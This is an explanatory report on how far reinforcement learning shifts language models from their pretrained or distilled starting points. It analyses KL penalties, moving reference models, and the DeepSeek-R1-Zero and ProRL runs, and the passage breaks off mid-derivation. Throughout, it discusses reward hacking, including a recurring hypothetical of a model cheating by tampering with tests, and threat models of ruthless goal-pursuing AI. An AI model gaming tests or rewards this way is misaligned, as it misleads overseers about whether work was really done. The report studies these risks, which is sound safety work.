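# Measuring how far reinforcement learning moves a model trained by distillation and repeated stages

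## Training stages, reference models and the small-update argument

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers train it in stages. Pretraining, the first stage, teaches it to continue text of every kind. The later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant or into a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Since late 2024, developers have devoted a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely.

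People who study AI safety care how much reinforcement learning changes a model. Pretraining text is mostly human writing, and a model that imitates it picks up recognisably human habits, but training on reward does not guarantee such habits. According to the small-update argument, one reason for optimism is that reinforcement learning changes a model too little to move it far from the dispositions it had after pretraining. Testing that claim requires a measure of change and a choice of which earlier version of the model to compare against.

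### What each stage does to a model

In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text, mostly from the web, through the network and adjusts the parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A saved copy of the parameters is a checkpoint, and the copy at the end of this stage is the pretrained checkpoint, or base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, shows how a base model continues a plain prompt. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produces the right name, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on Llama 3.1, produces only George W. Bush's name and his dates in office.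 Many developers now end pretraining with a phase called mid-training, which uses selected data that often includes worked reasoning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on a fixed set of prompts with example responses. The model learns the question-and-answer format and the skills and style that the examples show. InstructGPT, OpenAI's recipe from around the time of the first ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples, mainly from human writers. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them from other models, including GPT-4o.

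Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can copy the teacher's text or learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token in it. A cold start is a first round of fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, before any reinforcement learning.

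Rejection sampling is a way of making fine-tuning data. The developer draws many responses to each prompt, commonly 10 to 30, scores them all, keeps the best and runs ordinary SFT on those. In Lambert's example, four responses to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the developer keeps the first and discards the other three. The responses usually come from the model being trained, though some developers mix in responses from other models.

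Reinforcement learning also starts from sampled responses, but it uses the bad ones too. Each update raises the probability of responses that scored well and lowers that of responses that scored badly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network that predicts human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. The reward usually covers the whole response, so many thousands of tokens of reasoning may receive a single pass or fail.

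Much of the intuition behind the small-update argument appears in a comparison of training to a cake. Yann LeCun compared learning to a cake in 2016, and *Lecture 5* of Lambert's course on post-training applies the comparison to language models. Pretraining is the bulk of the cake, SFT is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Lambert adds that for agents (models that act through tools over many steps), reinforcement learning may take a larger share of compute than the cherry suggests.

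### KL divergence and the reference model

The usual measure of how far a model's output has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is in nats when the logarithm is natural. Here P is normally the current model and Q an earlier one. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

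Suppose a model faces a programming task that it can either attempt honestly or cheat on, by tampering with the tests. The earlier checkpoint cheats in 1% of attempts and the current model in 50%. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.956 - 0.342 = 1.614 \text{ nats}.$$

With the two models swapped, the KL divergence is 0.637 nats. Engineers still call it "KL distance", although a true distance would be the same in both directions.

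During reinforcement learning the developer often keeps a frozen copy of an earlier checkpoint, the reference model, and charges the current model for moving away from it. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity that training maximises is then

$$r_{\text{task}}(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where π stands for a model's probabilities and β sets the strength of the penalty. Estimating the divergence is simple. The training code samples a response from the current model, adds up the log-probabilities that the current model gives to its tokens, and subtracts the same sum for the reference.

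The penalty for diverging from the reference model was originally meant to keep the text sensible and had little to do with dispositions. A model trained too hard against an imperfect reward can repeat itself, switch languages mid-answer, or produce mathematics that reads well but is badly wrong. According to Lambert, the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model (the checkpoint after SFT) and sometimes an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. A small divergence from either is therefore not evidence of a small divergence from the pretrained checkpoint.

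Nor does a penalty hold a model close unless β is large relative to the rewards. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the same course, derives the distribution that maximises the penalised objective:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to one. In the cheating example, suppose the reference model cheats 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for cheating and 0 for an honest attempt because the task is too hard. With β = 1, the best policy cheats 2.7% of the time. With β = 0.2 it cheats 60% of the time, and with β = 0.05, the value Lambert reports for the open training code open-instruct, it cheats practically always. A short run may stop well before that optimum, and real rewards have other scales.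 Still, a KL penalty in a recipe is very weak evidence that the model stayed close to its reference.

Many recipes no longer include a KL penalty. Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped it to help learning. The GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert and his co-authors tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal. They found that it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set its coefficient, β, to zero. Developers of such agents now worry more about a mismatch between the model in training and the copy that generates its responses. Limiting that mismatch stabilises training but does not tie the model to any earlier checkpoint. Without a penalty, the argument that updates will be small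 has to rest on reinforcement learning's own tendency to find solutions near its starting point in KL, which *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) reports.

### The small-update argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Pretraining on human text gives a model human-like dispositions.
2. Reinforcement learning moves the model only a little from where it starts.
3. So the final model stays near those human-like dispositions.

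The first premise draws on a broader optimism about imitation. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction. But a model that resembles humans can still behave badly. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points to Sydney, the Bing chatbot of early 2023, which was badly misaligned in a very human way and by his account had gone through pretraining and SFT but no reinforcement learning. The premise offers a comparison, in that human failings are familiar and most are milder than the single-minded pursuit of a score by any available means, which Byrnes expects when reinforcement learning itself builds a system's capabilities.

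Byrnes has also made the best case for the second premise. In July 2026 he argued that language models still get most of their capabilities from imitative learning, by which he means pretraining and SFT. His central reason is that an hour of computing spent on reinforcement learning conveys far less information than an hour spent on imitation. Toby Ord estimated the amounts in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token of pretraining text, because that is how much information it takes to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Later in pretraining, the figure falls to about 3 bits because the model can already predict much of the text. As a check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens,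 which also gives 3 bits per token.

In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole attempt yields at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. Ord thinks attempts of more than 10,000 tokens are reasonable to assume for early reasoning models, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than late pretraining. If attempts run to a million tokens, for tasks that take a person an hour or two, late pretraining provides millions of times more information per token. Byrnes concludes that even if RLVR took half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information and, unless the learning rates differ drastically, about 0.01% of the change to the weights.

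Byrnes also cites the legibility of current models' reasoning as evidence. The reward in RLVR generally ignores the chain of thought, so it creates no pressure to keep the reasoning readable. A model that owed most of its ability to RLVR should therefore reason in something like gibberish, but current models reason mostly in legible language. A commenter objected that a model's internal processing can change substantially while its text stays readable. Byrnes agreed, but claimed only that reinforcement learning cannot have totally transformed the model while its reasoning stayed legible.

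Byrnes also uses a made-up but useful example to count what he calls bits of selection. Imitation raises a model's chance of solving some problem from vanishingly small to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from 0.1% to 90%. The first step counts as 322 bits and the second as about 10. The example draws on experiments in which models without RLVR solved the same problems as models with it when given up to about a thousand tries. Byrnes warns against relying too heavily on these experiments, because they are old by the field's standards and used open models well short of the frontier.

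Byrnes is still not optimistic, because he thinks that models get some niceness from imitation and that RLVR dilutes it more the longer it goes on. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he considers models left to build up new knowledge by themselves for subjective centuries. He argues that something has to select which new ideas to keep, and that this selection has to be grounded in consequences or errors will compound. As the process continued, the influence of pretraining would fade until everything came from the selection. The small-update argument therefore applies, at most, to the amounts of reinforcement learning that developers have used so far.

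### Why a few bits may be enough

The information figures are valid upper limits, but a model that receives little information may still change substantially in what it is disposed to do. Ord himself cautions that a model may not learn all the information available, that graded rewards could convey more than one bit, and that the value of a bit depends on what it is about. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board almost never is.

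Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, uses that difference in an explanation he labels speculative. Reinforcement learning on language models often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, while repeated SFT on a model's own successful attempts does worse, even though it gives a training signal on every token. He suggests that most of the signal in next-token prediction has no bearing on whether the attempt succeeds and acts as noise, while the reward carries few bits but all of them concern success. He agrees that reinforcement learning moves the parameters only a short distance, but adds in a footnote that in large models a short distance in parameter space can be a long one in policy space, that is, in behaviour. Any argument that uses small weight changes as evidence of stable dispositions has to address this possibility.

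A commenter on Byrnes's post applied the same objection to goals. Nearly all the facts a model learns in pretraining, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, are irrelevant to alignment. Goals, general reasoning and the ability to learn from context matter a great deal and might have a very short description; the commenter noted that a complete reinforcement learning script fits in 500 lines of Python. If so, a training stage's share of the total information is almost no evidence of its share of influence over goals. The commenter added that nobody has a reasonable bound on how quickly reinforcement learning dilutes the niceness from earlier post-training.

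In Byrnes's own example, ten bits of selection raised a success rate from 0.1% to 90%. The arithmetic is the same for bad behaviour, so ten bits could make a rare bad disposition just as common if the reward favoured it.

He replied that pretraining does matter to a model's goals. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model can use tools, such expectations can turn into real goal-directed action that still follows the human pattern. He conceded that he could not derive a bound on dilution from first principles, "but at least we have some empirical data by now". This did little to reassure the commenter, who thought training might yield a ruthless agent with leftover human reflexes, or a human-like one with ruthless instincts that it does not endorse. The commenter added that the pretraining distribution is so wide that staying inside it rules out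 little. Byrnes called this a very reasonable stance.

The data he had in mind only partly support the optimistic view. He said that current models are sometimes ruthless in pursuing a goal but often are not, and he considered it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of RLVR was enough to make the problem visible. Another participant relayed a colleague's summary of post-training research, which was that little changes inside the model and that its output on pretraining data stays close in KL to the base model's. This supports the second premise, but a model could predict ordinary web text exactly as before and still behave quite differently when it has a terminal, a task and a test suite to satisfy.

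### Closeness in KL and closeness in plans

A separate forum discussion considered how much safety comes from keeping a model close, in KL divergence, to a starting point known to be good. One hopeful contributor had reviewed the main reinforcement learning methods from 1992 to 2024 and saw a trend towards limiting how far each update can shift the probabilities of the model's actions. The contributor argued that a model trained this way should be less prone to bizarre solutions, such as getting a woman out of a burning building by blowing up the building, unless something similar had already worked for it. The contributor admitted that these methods limit change in the distribution over actions, while safety requires limiting change in the distribution over outcomes.

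The reply was that a KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It stops the model from producing gibberish and, if β is high enough, forces it to write natural-looking English. But it does little to constrain long-term plans, so a model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking (earning the reward in a way the designer never intended).

A penalty on whole responses does technically cover plans, because the divergence between two distributions over responses is at least as large as the divergence between the rates at which those responses follow any particular plan. But a small divergence still allows a large change in how often a plan is followed. In the earlier example, moving from cheating 1% of the time to 50% needs only 1.61 nats, which averages 0.00016 nats per token over a 10,000-token response. An engineer watching the average could easily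 miss it. So the reply is right in practice, at least for plans that the reference model already follows now and then. The penalty does offer some protection against plans with a negligible probability under the reference, because adopting them requires a larger divergence.

Another forum contributor compared the penalty to quantilization, a proposal for optimising only mildly by choosing at random among the better options from a trusted distribution. On this account, developers who penalise distance from the pretrained model have adopted a safety method by accident, because they needed the penalty to keep the output coherent. The same contributor pointed out that they could lose this protection by running many stages of reinforcement learning and measuring the penalty in each from the model that the previous stage produced. Every stage would then stay close to its own reference while the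 model gradually moved away from the trusted distribution.

### Several starting points and several updates

The small-update argument is stated for one starting point and one update, but current training recipes have several of each. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that many later developers copied, alternates fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so "where it starts" could mean the pretrained checkpoint, the checkpoint after cold-start fine-tuning, or whichever model served as the reference in the last stage. A model's drift is the change in its output or behaviour relative to a named earlier checkpoint, called the baseline. A drift figure without a baseline cannot support the argument's second premise.

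Mid-training makes the choice of reference model harder. Millidge says that one of its purposes is to reduce the number of bits between the models before and after reinforcement learning. When it succeeds, the reinforcement learning update is small because mid-training has already moved the model part of the way.

A model's weight lineage is the chain of checkpoints that were successively updated to produce it. Its data lineage is the set of models whose outputs were used as training data at any stage. Suppose a developer trains model A with a great deal of reinforcement learning, collects A's best answers by rejection sampling, and fine-tunes the original pretrained checkpoint on them to make model B. B's weight lineage contains no reinforcement learning, but its data lineage includes A, and the text B learned to imitate reflects whatever reinforcement learning did to A's way of working.

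If one company trains a model with RLVR, its reasoning ends up on the internet, and a second company fine-tunes on that reasoning, Byrnes would count the second company's training as reinforcement learning, even though it takes the form of imitation. He sets this case aside as unlikely to come up because he is interested in large companies that train on their own data. But his rule also applies to a company that fine-tunes on the best outputs of its own earlier reinforcement learning run, so that SFT would count as reinforcement learning rather than learning from human data.

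## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a penalty measured from a reference that moves

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is about the simplest case for testing the small-update argument. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, applied reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained checkpoint DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The company skipped SFT because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on this model and the later DeepSeek-R1. V3-Base is therefore the only model that can count as R1-Zero's starting point. However, the KL penalty measured distance from V3-Base for only the first 400 of the run's 10,400 steps.

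### The GRPO objective

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). (A policy is a model regarded as a rule for choosing outputs.) For each question q, a recent copy of the model, π_old, generates a group of G outputs. Training then adjusts the current model, π_θ, to maximise the following quantity, averaged over questions:

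$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\hat{D}_i\Big],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}.$$

The advantage, A_i, expresses how much better output i scored than the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

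Suppose 4 of 16 outputs are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct output has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one output is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 score the same, the group provides no signal about the task. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually needs a second network of about the same size as the model to predict rewards. GRPO does without this network by comparing outputs within the group.

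For R1-Zero, the reward r was the sum of an accuracy score, from a program that checked the answer, and a format score for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning or whether a person could read it. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models here because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large training runs.

The ratio ρ_i compares an output's probability under the current model with its probability under π_old, the copy that generated it. Clipping removes any further benefit from raising a good output's ratio above 1 + ε or lowering a bad one's below 1 − ε. DeepSeek gives no ε for R1-Zero, but it set ε to 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. The upper limit is then an elevenfold increase, and the lower limit is −9, which never applies because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. Whatever the value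 of ε, clipping would limit only how fast the model changes, because π_old was regularly replaced. Each round of sampling produced 8,192 outputs, enough for 16 updates, and the newest model then became π_old for the next round.

The last term is the KL penalty, which DeepSeek estimates for each output as

$$\hat{D}_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-1.$$

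If the outputs come from the current model, the first fraction averages to one and cancels the final −1, leaving the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence. This estimate is never negative, whereas the plain difference of log-probabilities can be negative for a single output.

Lambert notes that in RLHF, developers normally subtract the penalty from the reward, but GRPO puts it directly in the loss, so it does not enter the advantage. DeepSeek preferred GRPO's approach because PPO's version penalizes the model at every token, and the company argues that the accumulated penalty may discourage the long responses it hoped to get.

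The penalty was also very weak, with β set to 0.001. In the earlier cheating example, moving from 1% to 50% took 1.61 nats. At DeepSeek's β, the penalty for that move is 0.0016, while the average reward rises by 0.49. Normalisation makes the penalty even weaker relative to the reward, because it divides the reward by its standard deviation. For a pass-or-fail reward that is at most about 0.5, so the division at least roughly doubles the reward's weight. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) has a β of 0.04, forty times as large.

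### A reference replaced every 400 steps

Each training step used 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, or 512 outputs, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, roughly two-thirds of the computing that DeepSeek reports for the whole R1 project after pretraining. Under Ord's limit of one bit per output graded pass or fail, the accuracy reward supplied at most 5.3 million bits. At his figure of 3 bits per token, V3-Base's pretraining text supplied about 44 trillion bits. R1-Zero should therefore be a clear example of a small update, as measured by information.

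Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. This divides the run into 26 intervals of equal length. In the k-th interval, the penalty estimates

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{400(k-1)}\big),$$

where π₀ is V3-Base, π₄₀₀ is the model after 400 steps, and so on. V3-Base is absent from the objective for the remaining 10,000 steps.

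DeepSeek explains in an appendix, Supplementary A.3, why it updated the reference periodically. Training a model to reason at length may take thousands of steps, over which "the trained policy can diverge significantly from the initial reference policy". The updates were meant to balance the model's freedom to explore against the stability of training. DeepSeek kept this explanation in the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The explanation casts some doubt on the second premise of the small-update argument, because the developers expected the model to move far enough that a fixed reference would cause problems. However, it describes only what can happen and includes no measurement.

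At each reset, the current model and the reference are identical, so the penalty is zero however far both are from V3-Base. It then restrains movement in every direction for the next 400 steps. A habit the model picks up during one interval is part of the reference in the next, so the penalty then slightly discourages losing it. The penalty for moving back towards V3-Base is the same as for any other move with the same divergence. The successive changes could partly cancel or keep adding up, a question that arises more sharply with ProRL, a later recipe.

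GRPO can use either a fixed or a moving reference. According to *Target Policy Optimization*, the original DeepSeekMath setup measures the penalty from a reference policy such as the SFT checkpoint, while iterative variants can use the current policy. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) describes a run in which the reference is fixed at the starting model. In such a run, the logged penalty also measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, at least on the training questions. For R1-Zero, the logged penalty would drop to zero every 400 steps, so its final value would not give the distance from V3-Base.

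*Target Policy Optimization* also shows that a penalty can be useful even when it isn't measured from the starting point. Its experiments trained models from scratch and penalized divergence from the copy that had generated the current batch. When the reward came only at the end of an attempt, removing this penalty made GRPO collapse, with errors rising over training. The penalty kept the model close to the data from which its advantages were calculated.

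### What changed over the run

The clearest change was in mathematics. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. On MATH, a set of problems graded by difficulty, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

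*DeepSeek-R1* also reports the model's benchmark scores before and after reinforcement learning. The AIME score in the first column below is from the start of the run.

| Benchmark | V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6 | 77.9 |
| MMLU (multiple choice in 57 subjects) | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20.1 | 30.3 |
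| IF-Eval (explicit instructions about the output) | 58.6 | 46.6 |

The score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, hardly changed. Rewarding the model only on mathematics, code, science and logic questions made its instruction following worse by 12 points, although the reward never penalised following instructions.

The AIME result is a change in capability, or at least in reliability. V3-Base already succeeded on 15.6% of attempts, and by Byrnes's way of counting, the rise to 77.9% is only 2.3 bits of selection. DeepSeek interprets the result similarly. It says that the pretrained checkpoint had substantial potential for reasoning, partly because of the mathematics and code in its web data, and that reinforcement learning selects the better of the solutions the checkpoint could already generate. However, the average over problems hides cases where the starting rate was close to zero and the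 selection was much stronger.

The model's style also changed. DeepSeek had three people choose ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one output, an intermediate version of the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek calls this an aha moment for both the model and its researchers.

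These counts could rise even if the rate of the ten words per thousand stayed constant, because responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, at about step 8,200, and attributes a jump in both length and accuracy at that point to the change. The spikes in "wait" came at around the same time, so the new limit may explain some of what the paper presents as the model's self-evolution. The presence of "wait" also doesn't establish that the model checked anything after writing it.

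Longer answers are partly a change in style and partly a change in capability. The extra tokens let the model test a result and try another approach, and some of the gain in accuracy probably depends on them.

R1-Zero's reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing arises because V3-Base learned mostly from those two languages. Pretraining explains which languages were available, but reinforcement learning seems to have encouraged the mixing. When DeepSeek trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model without rewarding it for keeping to one language, its language consistency gradually deteriorated during training. R1-Zero had no reward for readable reasoning and no lasting tie to V3-Base, yet after 10,400 steps it was still reasoning in human languages. That supports Byrnes's argument from legibility that reinforcement learning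 had not totally transformed such models, though the decline in readability is evidence of some movement in the direction he would expect.

None of this measures dispositions, meaning what a model tends to do when several courses of action are open to it. AIME tests whether the model can reach the right number, without giving it a choice between admitting failure and getting credit dishonestly. Word counts and language mixing describe how the reasoning looks. A lower IF-Eval score could mean that the model is less willing to follow instructions or merely that it has become worse at formatting. DeepSeek ran its safety evaluations on R1 and on DeepSeek-V3, the assistant it made from V3-Base, but not on R1-Zero.

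The run also offered few opportunities to reinforce bad dispositions. R1-Zero produced text, and separate programs compared its answers with known solutions or ran its code against hidden tests. It had no terminal it could use to alter those tests. If R1-Zero turned out to be as honest as V3-Base, that would be only modest evidence about agents whose training environments do contain such opportunities.

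### The unreported distance from V3-Base

DeepSeek did not publish a KL distance between R1-Zero and V3-Base, either for the finished model or for any point in the run. Like the cheating rates in the earlier example, the AIME success rates do set a minimum for the average divergence per response on these problems:

$$0.779\ln\frac{0.779}{0.156}+0.221\ln\frac{0.221}{0.844}\approx 0.96\ \text{nats}.$$

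This lower bound applies to the models as DeepSeek sampled them for the test. It is weak because it counts only whether the answer was right and ignores changes in length, wording and language. An average of 0.01 nats per token over a 10,000-token response would total 100 nats. The true figure could be anywhere above the minimum, and the KL coefficient does not narrow the range.

Outsiders could estimate the divergence between R1-Zero and V3-Base from sampled responses, since the weights of both models are openly available. The result would depend heavily on the prompts. Competition problems, on which the reward acted directly, would probably show a much larger divergence than ordinary web text. Prompts that offer a chance to cheat would be more informative about dispositions than either.

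## ProRL and the arithmetic of resetting the reference

DeepSeek reset R1-Zero's reference on a fixed schedule, while NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) resets the reference when training stalls. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA used resets to keep one small model, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, improving through eight successive runs. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned to imitate R1's outputs. NVIDIA calls this starting model the base model, so the baseline for NVIDIA's claims is a distilled model, not a pretrained checkpoint.

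### Why NVIDIA resets the reference

The training set had 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Programs scored the responses as pass or fail in mathematics and science, and on a graded scale elsewhere. NVIDIA set β to 0.0001, a tenth of the value for R1-Zero. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly 500 hours on 32 GPUs. Liu and colleagues mention "hundreds of thousands of steps" but give no total. At 200,000 steps, each would have taken nine seconds, so these steps probably aren't full rounds of sampling and updating.

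NVIDIA kept a KL penalty because it slowed entropy collapse, in which a model commits early to a narrow range of outputs and stops exploring. But the penalty against a fixed reference grows as the model moves away from that reference. Liu and colleagues observed that the KL term may eventually dominate the loss, after which the updates shrink and progress stalls.

It is surprising that such a weak penalty could dominate the loss. This may be partly because the advantages in each GRPO group add up to zero, so the reward part of the loss averages close to zero. A tiny KL term can then be the largest part of the logged loss without having the largest effect on the weights.

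A "hard reset" makes the current model the new reference and clears the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. NVIDIA did this when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The first run ended with a sharp drop in scores on competitive programming problems, and the scores rose again after a hard reset with otherwise unchanged settings. Two more resets came in the sixth and seventh runs, when NVIDIA also doubled the responses per problem from 16 to 32. If every new run began with a reset, there were seven resets in total.

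The benefit may not come entirely from the new reference, because clearing the optimizer could help by itself, and several later runs also changed the data or the reward. Still, training continued to produce gains long after the first run had stalled. Liu and colleagues report average improvements over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. (Their evaluation section gives slightly higher figures for three of these.)

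### Whether the trained model found new solutions

NVIDIA's ProRL paper used this model to make a stronger claim, that reinforcement learning can discover solution pathways "entirely absent in base models" given enough training time and unfamiliar tasks. The most striking evidence was a set of tasks that the starting model never solved, however many times NVIDIA sampled it, but the trained model always did. If the claim is right, reinforcement learning does more than make existing solutions more likely.

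Byrnes was not persuaded, though he said he had only skimmed the paper. Suppose a problem requires 20 correct steps in a row and the starting model takes each one correctly 10% of the time. It will solve the problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model will succeed in about 36% of attempts. The solution will look entirely new even though the starting model already took each step fairly often.

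The reply answers NVIDIA's claim about novelty well, but it does little to support the small-update argument. Going from 10% to 95% on one step takes 2.0 nats. For the whole solution, the change in success rate alone implies a divergence of at least 15.8 nats. Similarly, a harmful plan that nobody would ever see the starting model complete could become common through a moderate change to each of its steps. Reinforcement learning would have to improve the steps on easier tasks first, because a plan that succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts never earns a reward.

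A zero success rate can also result from formatting errors. The starting model did badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers in a LaTeX box instead of the tags the puzzles required. Some of the 54.8% gain on logic puzzles therefore comes from learning the answer format. On harder categories, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which Liu and colleagues attribute to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

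Others disagree about whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that completed 86.9% of its test tasks in a single attempt, whereas its starting model completed 58.9% when given four attempts. They conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the model could do. Four attempts is a weak test, however, because earlier experiments gave untrained models up to about a thousand. Verma (2026) takes the opposite view in "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", a chapter of *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about runs on one or a few GPUs.

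### What the resets add up to

As Lambert's formula showed, the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β), and *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that this optimum is unique. Now suppose that training reaches the optimum, the developer makes the result the new reference, and training begins again with the same reward and the same β. Writing π₀ for the original model,

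$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta},\qquad \pi_n \propto \pi_0\, e^{n r/\beta}.$$

The final expression is the optimum for a single stage with a penalty of β/n, so n converged stages leave the model where it would have been if the developer had never reset the reference and had divided the penalty by n. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) makes the same observation about diffusion models, where repeated updates to the reference "can accumulate tilt" (the exponential reweighting).

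R1-Zero had 26 intervals with β at 0.001, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 0.00004. If one response scores 0.001 more than another, one interval trained to convergence would multiply the odds in its favor by e, or about 2.7. After 26 such intervals, the factor would be e²⁶, or about 200 billion. The penalty would therefore barely restrain the model over the whole run, even though it looks like a mild restraint over one interval.

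For a pass-or-fail reward, though, the resets would hardly matter. Correct responses score one point more than incorrect ones, so even one converged stage would multiply their odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰. The model would then give only correct responses, in the same proportions to one another as before, and further stages wouldn't change those proportions because the responses all have the same reward.

Real runs fall short of these optima. Four hundred steps are unlikely to bring a model of R1-Zero's size to convergence, especially since groups with identical scores give GRPO no signal. Training also cannot reinforce a response that the model never samples. The converged model would solve every training problem that V3-Base could solve at all. At the end of its run, R1-Zero still failed 22% of its AIME attempts, although those were test problems.

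Real runs can also move in directions that the formula does not predict. For example, the optimum preserves the variety among equally good responses, but entropy collapse destroys it. So β/n describes how much movement the penalty would allow at convergence, not how far any particular run moved.

### The cost of keeping only correct samples

Reweighting by a pass-or-fail reward until no incorrect responses remain gives the same distribution as rejection sampling. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) expresses rejection sampling's filter as a weight of one for correct responses and zero for incorrect ones.

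The divergence between the filtered data and the model that produced it has a simple form. Let π be the model and p its pass rate on a given question. The filtered distribution q gives each correct response the probability π(y)/p, so

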